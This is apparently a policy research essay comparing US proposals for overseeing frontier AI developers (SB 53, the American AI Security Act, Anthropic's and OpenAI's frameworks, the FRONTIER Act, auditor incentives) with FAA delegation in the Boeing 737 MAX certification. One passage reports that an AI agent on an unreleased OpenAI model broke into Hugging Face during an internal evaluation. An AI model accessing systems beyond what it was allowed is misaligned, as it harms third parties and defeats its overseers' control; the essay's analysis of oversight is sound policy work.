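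Haldane's argument is partly statistical. A model with many parameters has to estimate each one from past data. If there is little data, the estimates pick up chance patterns, and the model can predict worse than a crude rule that needs no estimates. Haldane drew on investment research by Victor DeMiguel and colleagues, who had calculated that with 25 assets, an investor would need about 250 years of monthly data before a standard optimising formula beat dividing the money equally.

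Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 large banks around the 2008 financial crisis. The leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets and ignores how risky they are, distinguished the banks that failed from those that survived better than the risk-weighted ratio did. They recommended simpler rules with a larger role for the leverage ratio. This ratio also gives a bank fewer numbers to adjust in its own favor, and an official needs much less expertise to check it.

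Simple rules work best when the events that matter are rare, past data are scarce and firms can influence the inputs to a complex rule. They also need a measure that tracks the danger and is hard to manipulate. The 1988 accord was simple but lacked such a measure, because banks could keep their risky loans and sell the safe ones. The leverage ratio has the same weakness, since it treats a government bond and a loan to a failing company alike. In many countries it was not a binding requirement before the crisis, so banks there had little reason to manipulate it, and it may predict failure less well once they do. Basel III sensibly uses it alongside risk weights, so that if a bank games one rule, the other may still constrain it.

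Frontier AI meets the conditions about rare events and scarce data, but it is hard to find an equivalent of the leverage ratio for it. The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to count, and SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to help define which models it covers. But computing is an imperfect guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. A rule about procedure may work better. Lawmakers could forbid a release until an outside team had tested the model for 30 days, without having to know how dangerous the model was. However, the outside team would still need the skill to test it.

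Even a regulator that could write a good rule may never get the chance. In a University of Chicago Law Review article on financial crises, Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that members of Congress have reasons to pass too few laws against future harms. The costs of prevention come now, the firms that bear them lobby against the law, and members care most about their next election. Opponents can also exploit uncertainty about whether the harm will happen. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that industry self-regulation will likely become a primary form of AI governance in the near term because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge agency rules.

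Wheeler himself accepts part of the objection. In *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), he called it risky to legislate in the middle of a technological change, because lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. He still thought legislation was important, since companies act in their own interest without rules. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose a new expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency. They also describe how the US government acted without one. In June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's latest models, and the company had to cut off access to them. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Officials had shown that they could stop a developer, but there was no published safety standard for the company to follow.

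Experience in nuclear power weakens the case for keeping industry out of safety judgments. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer over nearly five decades. The article argues that this worked because the industry supplied the best experts, and warns that review by people without the right knowledge "can be worse than nothing". Throughout that period, though, a federal commission licensed the reactors and could shut them down. The article also argues that firms in other industries regulate themselves partly because they fear government intervention,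 and that the US government may no longer be able to make that threat believable in AI.

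## The case for dividing the tasks between firms, auditors and the state

American nuclear power combines industry inspection with government licensing. People who favour dividing tasks this way think the usual argument for or against delegation is too broad, and ask instead which of the five tasks a firm should do. A firm holds the product and the data, so it can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else. On this view, it should not also write the standard, judge its own compliance and decide whether to go ahead, all of which a developer does under SB 53.

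Supporters of this view disagree about who should take over those tasks. Some want a public body to write the standard and grant or refuse approval. Others want third-party audits, done by a body that is neither the firm nor the regulator, with the state supervising the auditors. Members of Congress and AI companies made federal proposals of both kinds in 2026, but none had become law by the end of November.

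### A public gate for private evidence

*Certified Safe* (2024), an early design, adapted the FAA's certification of new aircraft types to AI. A developer would need the regulator's permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing. It would have to describe the model, the timetable, the abilities it expected and its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer could release the model only if the results met every requirement, and would then have to follow conditions on how people could use the model.

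*Certified Safe* called the FAA's process remarkably successful because American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, a count that excludes the 737 MAX crashes. A regulator that copied the process would also have to decide whether to let developers' own staff make findings of compliance. The paper did acknowledge main obstacles in the science, including writing complete requirements for a safe model and designing experiments that reliably showed a model met them.

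Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill for a simpler check before release, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026, MeriTalk reported. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

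Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot replace this review because they lack capacity and security clearances. The point about clearances is a good one, because testers who cannot see classified intelligence about how a hostile state is trying to build a weapon will find it harder to judge whether a model would help build it.

But the developer may release the model anyway if the government misses its deadline. The US drug law of 1938 had the same weakness, with a deadline of 60 days. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held it back by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. A similar power to restart the deadline would strengthen the NSA's position considerably, although a slow or hostile agency could use it to delay a release indefinitely.

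In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) asked for regulation of companies like itself. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three, and would publish a report on these risks every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions.

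Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that AI is advancing too fast for transparency alone to be sufficient, and that governments should have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. The detailed text offers lawmakers a choice of weaker and stronger powers. Under one option, an agency could act only on four kinds of violation:

- The company has not completed or published the required documents.
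- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could not stop a model that its own scientists thought dangerous if the company and a properly qualified evaluator disagreed with them. Anthropic includes this limit to guard against officials who might abuse their power, but it makes the scheme closer to an audit than to an approval gate. Anthropic says that, ideally, a government agency would be able to do the evaluator's work.

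### Auditors between the firm and the state

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for private auditors. They argue that publishing more information cannot create enough trust, because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors already deal with this problem by reading a company's confidential records and publishing a conclusion that outsiders can use. Private AI auditors would also spare governments from supplying all the expertise themselves. Some co-authors work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if audits became compulsory.

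Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can comment mainly on a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

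No AI audit available today could rule out deception like Volkswagen's. An audit can still catch carelessness and honest optimism, which may be more common.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine training, security, the allocation of computing power and the way managers make safety decisions, as well as the finished model. Auditors would interview staff and could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Their conclusions would need an expiry condition, since a developer can change a model enough to make a report misleading within days or weeks.

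OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, combines private audits with government testing. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing unit, had enough staff and equipment, it would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. It could not approve or block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. OpenAI said it did not want a "single institutional gatekeeper".

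Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She accepts that there is real value in not having one government censor between a company and its customers, and thinks publicity and later liability could work for most risks, though not for catastrophes. She criticises the deadline because the rule would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. She would prefer a missed deadline to lead to a time-limited extension rather than automatic permission.

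The most detailed bill for using private auditors is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It defines a "large" developer as one that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Such a developer must publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an auditor each year to check whether it has followed the framework. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. It must also hire a verifier, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

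Lawmakers referred the bill to two House committees on the day of its introduction (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September OpenAI backed parts of it, the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The sponsors had not settled what should happen to state laws. In July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) said that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas, and listed SB 53 among the laws affected. On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect the public more than the federal one, but no bill text had followed a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027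 will lapse.

The timing matters because few qualified auditors exist yet. Khan, the think-tank analyst, warned that OpenAI's blueprint could lead Congress to cancel state laws quickly, while federal test methods and qualified assessors took years to develop. SB 53 is already in force, so the public could have less protection for a time.

### What a checker could see and stop

| Proposal | Who checks | What the checker can see | What can stop a release |
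|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | A regulator | Training plans, then the results of agreed experiments | The regulator withholds permission to train or release |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The model, its safety tests and release plans | The developer has not carried out NSA recommendations, unless the NSA is late |
| Anthropic's framework | An independent evaluator, then an agency | Unredacted risk report, most capable models, answers to questions | An agency or a court acts on a listed violation |
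| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI before release; a private auditor each year | The model and its safeguards; compliance with the developer's framework | Only the developer's own decision |
| FRONTIER Act | A private auditor; a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Unredacted records, staff and systems | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |

A check before public release can come too late. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was using an unreleased OpenAI model, so a check before release would not have prevented the break-in. *Certified Safe* would require permission before training, and the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to assess the risks of a company's internal use of its models. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or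 shutdown after an incident. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that the company offers to others, so Broadband Breakfast asked whether it would apply to a case like this one.

### Who pays the auditor?

Under most of these schemes, the company hires and pays the people who check it. Auditors who want to keep a client have a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks them to be. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit work. Enron collapsed the following year after it emerged that its accounts had hidden enormous debts. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

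The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers. An auditor that worked equally for all five would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's results, but the developer would still choose whom to hire the following year.

Licensed verifiers would face some pressure in the other direction, since the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has passed turn out to have inadequate safeguards. However, the bill also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Some qualified organisations might refuse the work without this protection, but it largely removes a threat that keeps financial auditors careful. Brundage and colleagues recommended narrower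 legal protection that avoids "a liability gap".

Another remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, having agencies rate them, and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. There is good experimental evidence for this approach from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on an experiment involving 473 factories, reported in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). For about half of the factories, auditors were allocated at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

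The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much the payment rule achieved alone. The repeat measurements probably mattered a great deal, and it is easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than to recheck a judgment about whether a model could help a terrorist. Even so, random assignment and pooled fees look like inexpensive improvements, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced requires neither.

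Khan raises the more direct alternative of having government staff do the assessments. Private assessors are most useful when there are too many products for officials to handle, and five developers do not produce that many. She concedes that the volume could grow with the number of model versions. The government would also need the same scarce experts as private assessors, and many of them would have to come from the companies being assessed.

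### What an audit can find and change

An auditor who checks a company only against the company's own framework cannot find that the framework is wrong. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through every step of making a dangerous virus. The developer's tests then show that its model can guide a trained biologist through most of the steps. An auditor would have to report that the company had complied, however worrying the result. The annual audits in both OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act mainly check companies this way.

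For the largest companies, the bill's sponsors propose licensed verifiers, who must judge whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test allows a verifier to reject a weak framework but gives little guidance on how to make that judgment. Two competent verifiers could disagree completely about how many new medicines would justify a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic. Applicants for a licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary would have to find adequate. In practice, Congress would delegate much of the standard-writing to private verifiers.

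Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Fortune* that AI auditors need a written standard to inspect against, and that an independent board should write it (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). He distrusts a new federal agency because, after a Supreme Court decision in June, the president controls every agency except the Federal Reserve. His model is the body that writes international accounting standards. The accounting profession founded it in 1973 and ran it as a club until the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms. Public regulators can veto appointments to the board, but not its rules.

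This design is attractive, but it depended heavily on public power. The board became independent after 28 years, and only because a regulator made independence a condition of granting something the profession wanted. AI developers, by contrast, can already sell their models in the United States without anyone recognising their standards.

Even an auditor with a good standard may be unable to make a company act. Miranda Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In a paper she co-wrote in September, she also warned of industry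 capture and of rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses her objection. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable 90-day periods. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The company can demand a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order.

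Less urgent problems get a slower and weaker response. A company that receives a critical report has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The company must send the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the report. The bill leaves the timing of corrections to later regulations. If those regulations are weak, a company could disagree with its verifier, publish a redacted report and carry on without making the corrections. Brundage and colleagues suggest other tools, such as making audits a condition of government contracts and having insurers ask for them, but a company that needs neither the contracts nor the insurance could ignore these tools.

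### Five disputed questions

Part of this dispute is about how much power officials should have over private companies, which evidence cannot settle. The rest depends on five questions that evidence from aviation, banking and medicine can help answer.

- Can a regulator that has delegated most findings still catch a dangerous error? Supporters of delegation expect so and critics expect not, and the 737 MAX tests both predictions.
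- Do firms shade their numbers when their own models set the requirement? If banks did so under the eyes of supervisors, developers who set their own capability thresholds are likely to do so too.
- Can the public trust private evidence if a public body sets the test and rechecks the data? An approval gate can work without government laboratories only if the answer is yes, and drug regulation is the longest trial of the idea.
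- Can a regulator build the expertise it lacks? The NSA would need it to review models within 60 days. Private audits reduce the need, but somebody in government must still be able to recognise a bad auditor.
- Is AI similar enough to aircraft, loans and medicines for their history to be a guide? Engineers know what a safe landing looks like, and banks eventually learn which borrowers default. AI has no comparable record, and a developer may change its model several times in the years that a new airliner takes to certify.

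## Can a regulator that has delegated still catch a dangerous error? The 737 MAX

During certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA could have examined any finding that Boeing's staff made on its behalf. It still approved the plane in March 2017, even though the software could repeatedly force the nose down after a single sensor failed. Whether delegation caused the mistake depends on which tasks the FAA had delegated, who knew about the flaw, and what the agency did with the information it had.

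### How the FAA divided the work

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules the design must meet. The manufacturer then writes certification plans, each explaining how it will show by analysis or testing that part of the design complies. Someone checks the evidence and makes a "finding of compliance", and the FAA issues the certificate when all the findings are in place. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches this design and is in a safe condition to fly.

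The MAX was a new version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amended type certificate. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA reassesses the parts a manufacturer changes and the areas those changes affect, while the rest of the aircraft can keep its old approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that this approach works for separate changes but does not adequately address their combined effects or how pilots respond to them.

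Boeing also obtained an exception from a modern rule requiring a system that ranks simultaneous warnings for pilots. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Members of Boeing's ODA unit made their findings by reviewing colleagues' analyses and test results. An FAA office supervised the unit and made the findings the agency had kept for itself. According to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, the two sides worked out this division between 2012 and 2014. The FAA was supposed to keep the plans that involved unusual features or raised the greatest safety concerns.

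The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans (32%). By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The Special Committee's initial count was slightly different, at 35 of 93. The delegated plans included those for the flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered the software involved in both crashes, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

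Many accounts of the crashes say instead that Boeing certified 96% of its own work. This figure comes from a July 2019 New York Times article, which cited an FAA official as saying that the agency was letting Boeing do so by 2018. It describes the company's certification work in general, a year after the FAA approved the MAX, and it is unclear how the official counted the work. The inspector general's 87% is a better figure for the MAX, but it counts plans, giving the plan for the flight controls the same weight as the plan for a minor system. Neither percentage includes the FAA's work on the aircraft as a whole, including setting the standards, agreeing the plans and issuing the certificate.

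### From a small correction to a powerful one

To save fuel, Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. In some steep turns at high speed, the engines produced lift that tended to push the nose up. This risked a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. US rules require the pilot to feel increasing resistance in the control column as the aircraft approaches a stall, but on the MAX the resistance did not increase as it should.

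Boeing solved the problem with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down slightly without any command from the pilot. The first version could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. It acted only if one sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and another showed the strong forces of a tight turn. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on each flight.

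Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, the general manager and the chief engineer of the MAX programme approved a redesign that extended MCAS to those conditions. Air pushes less strongly on the tail at low speed, so the software had to move the stabiliser further, and its limit rose to 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabiliser's full nose-down travel. A slow aircraft approaching a stall is not subject to the forces of a tight turn, so Boeing also stopped requiring those forces for MCAS to activate. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now set off the software during an ordinary climb after take-off.

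MCAS could also push the nose down again a few seconds after the pilot raised it with the electric switches on the control column, because using the switches reset the software. The House committee found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after the redesign. Michael Teal, the chief engineer, told the committee's staff that when he approved the change he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised directly.

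### How Boeing rated the danger

Aircraft designers sort possible failures into four categories, which determine how unlikely each failure must be. A "minor" failure may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours, a "major" one once in 100,000, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic outcome, so a system that could cause one cannot rely on a single sensor.

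Boeing did not put a false activation of MCAS in the top category. It rated the failure as major in normal flight, according to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, and as hazardous in the more extreme conditions for which it had designed the software. To show that a hazardous failure was rare enough, Boeing multiplied two probabilities. It took the chance that the aircraft would be in those extreme conditions as one in 1,000, which meant that the system itself could fail once in 10,000 hours:

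1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard industry practice. It considered that the FAA guidance that gave the figure of one in 1,000 was meant to help choose flight-test cases and did not justify less reliable equipment.

The lower ratings also depended on pilots correcting the error quickly. FAA guidance for test pilots often allows one second to notice a failure and three more to react, and Boeing assumed the same four seconds in its design. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so after four seconds it would have moved a little over one degree, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome. It would have taken just over nine seconds to reach the new limit of 2.5 degrees.

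In November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The rules did not require Boeing to share it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the House committee found no evidence that it did. At least four ODA unit members knew about it and did not tell the FAA.

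The FAA's own guidance was also weak. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second assumption. The three-second part dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA experiment had found that airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the problem. The FAA asked manufacturers to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was less than one second, so they could use the standard figure without defending it.

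### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing had strong reasons to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order by early 2017 and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training. Boeing staff agreed to describe it as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. An ODA unit member approved the plan.

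The FAA heard little about the software from the beginning. In May 2012, Boeing gave FAA officials a 482-slide briefing that mentioned MCAS in only two lines of text, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* recounts that the officials concentrated on the larger engines and the landing gear changes, which they regarded as greater risks. This was reasonable given what Boeing had told them, but it shows a problem with how the FAA chooses which work to keep rather than delegate. An agency that concentrates on unusual features usually depends on the manufacturer to tell it which features are unusual.

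After the 2016 redesign, Boeing did not send the FAA the certification documents that described the changes to MCAS, including its greater power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that the information had reached separate groups in fragments, so its significance was hard to see.

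Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, so most pilots did not know the software existed. The FAA officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated Forkner's request with the redesign's approval.

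Some ODA unit members noticed the weaknesses. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which the software worked against the pilot, a unit member raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted those concerns, and the unit member did not take them to the FAA. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague said he did not think so, but added that a pilot fighting the software could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which was the main danger in both later accidents.

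### Two crashes and a risk estimate

On 28 October 2018, a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly replaced angle-of-attack sensor that gave false readings, which caused MCAS to push the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

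The next day another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX should have warned pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but this alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft Boeing had delivered. Boeing had known about the fault since August 2017 and had planned to fix it in 2020.

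On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for stopping unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but the order did not name MCAS. In December an FAA analysis estimated that there would be about 15 accidents over the MAX fleet's service life if Boeing did not correct the software, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019. It accepted Boeing's plan to redesign the software and allowed the aircraft to keep flying in the meantime.

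An estimate of 15 accidents was alarming, but it covered decades of flying by a fleet that would grow to thousands of aircraft. Airlines had fewer than 400 at the time, so the estimate implied a fairly small risk during the months needed for a fix. The real risk was probably much higher. The first accident came 17 months after the MAX entered service, and the second 19 weeks later.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. The crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser, as the FAA's procedure required, but could not turn the manual wheel against the air pressure at high speed. They restored power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The two accidents killed 346 people, and a rescue diver died searching for victims of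 the first. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020. The first three safety issues in the FAA's (2022) summary of its review were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how much control it had over the stabiliser. The revised software compares both sensors, acts once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and lets the pilot overcome it with the control column.

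### Three investigations

The three main official investigations agreed on most of the facts but drew different conclusions about delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that most aviation authorities delegate some work and that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work on it was adequate. The team also found a shortage of experienced FAA specialists, outdated guidance, and signs of pressure on members of Boeing's unit. The FAA had set up the review, but the FAA employees on the team had not worked on certifying the MAX.

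The House committee's Democratic staff were more critical. After reviewing an estimated 600,000 pages of records, they concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing and that the industry had captured the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Unit members who lacked independence were probably less likely to pass on doubts to the FAA, although the survey does not show that pressure silenced anyone who worked on MCAS.

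The inspector general's final report, published in February 2021, fell between these positions. Limitations in the FAA's guidance and procedures led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Auditors concluded that Boeing's ODA did not ensure its members were independent enough of the company, and that the FAA had not yet adopted a system for focusing its oversight on the greatest risks. Gates's *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (2021) reported that the agency had relied on Boeing to point out significant changes. The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations.

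The investigators disagreed less about what happened than about whether better oversight would be enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review and, later, the Special Committee described conditions under which delegation works, but the Review did not show that the FAA could meet them while delegating 87% of the certification plans. The House committee showed that the FAA had not met them and took this as evidence that delegation had gone too far. None of the three compared the MAX with a similar project in which the FAA had made most of the findings itself.

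### Which errors came from delegation?

| Error | Who knew the relevant facts | Had the FAA delegated the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign | Boeing | Yes, by the end of the project |
| Boeing did not report the ten-second simulator result | Boeing, including at least four unit members | No, but the unit members were acting for the FAA |
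| The FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the crew manual | Boeing knew about the redesign; the FAA officials who agreed did not | No |
| The FAA's guidance accepted a four-second response without good evidence | The FAA and Boeing | No |
| The FAA's flight-test staff did not pass the changes on to its certification engineers | Boeing and part of the FAA | No |
| The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash | The FAA and Boeing | No |

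Delegation is most clearly to blame for the first error. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on its unusual use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, which pilots move with the control column. This is an informed guess made after the accidents, but it is plausible because the central question, what happens when the sensor is wrong, was basic.

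The second error is partly due to delegation. Nobody would have expected an ordinary Boeing engineer to tell the FAA about the simulator result, but unit members were acting for the FAA. The system was supposed to benefit from their inside knowledge, which in this case stayed in the company.

The FAA had kept the decisions behind the other four errors. It set the guidance on reaction times, and poor communication between its offices kept information from the engineers who needed it. By December 2018 it also had its own estimate of the danger. Bringing all the compliance findings back into the agency would not have corrected these errors, and the extra work and staff might have worsened the divisions between offices.

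MCAS was removed from the manual for a different reason. Boeing had misled the FAA officials who made that decision. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over this deception. The company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the conditions in which MCAS could operate. That group had delegated nothing to Boeing, but it still depended on the company for information.

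The recertification of the MAX also shows the limits of taking delegated work back. HSToday reported that the FAA kept the findings of compliance for the design changes instead of delegating them to Boeing's ODA. Even so, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded in December 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If they were right, a company can still influence the evidence even when FAA employees judge it independently.

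### New limits and a criminal case without a conviction

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, the Senate Commerce Committee records. The law did not abolish the ODA. Besides banning undue pressure on unit members, it made several changes that correspond closely to what went wrong with MCAS:

- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Knowingly withholding it can lead to a civil penalty.
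- The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- The FAA must approve the people whom a company appoints to its ODA unit, and unit members can communicate directly with the agency.

The duty to disclose is probably the most important of these. Had it existed in 2012, Boeing would have found it much harder to withhold the simulator result. But a company can only disclose a danger its staff recognise. The engineer who thought repeated activation was not a safety matter might have left it out in good faith. The limit on delegation works better in such a case, because FAA staff must examine the assumption even if nobody at the company doubts it.

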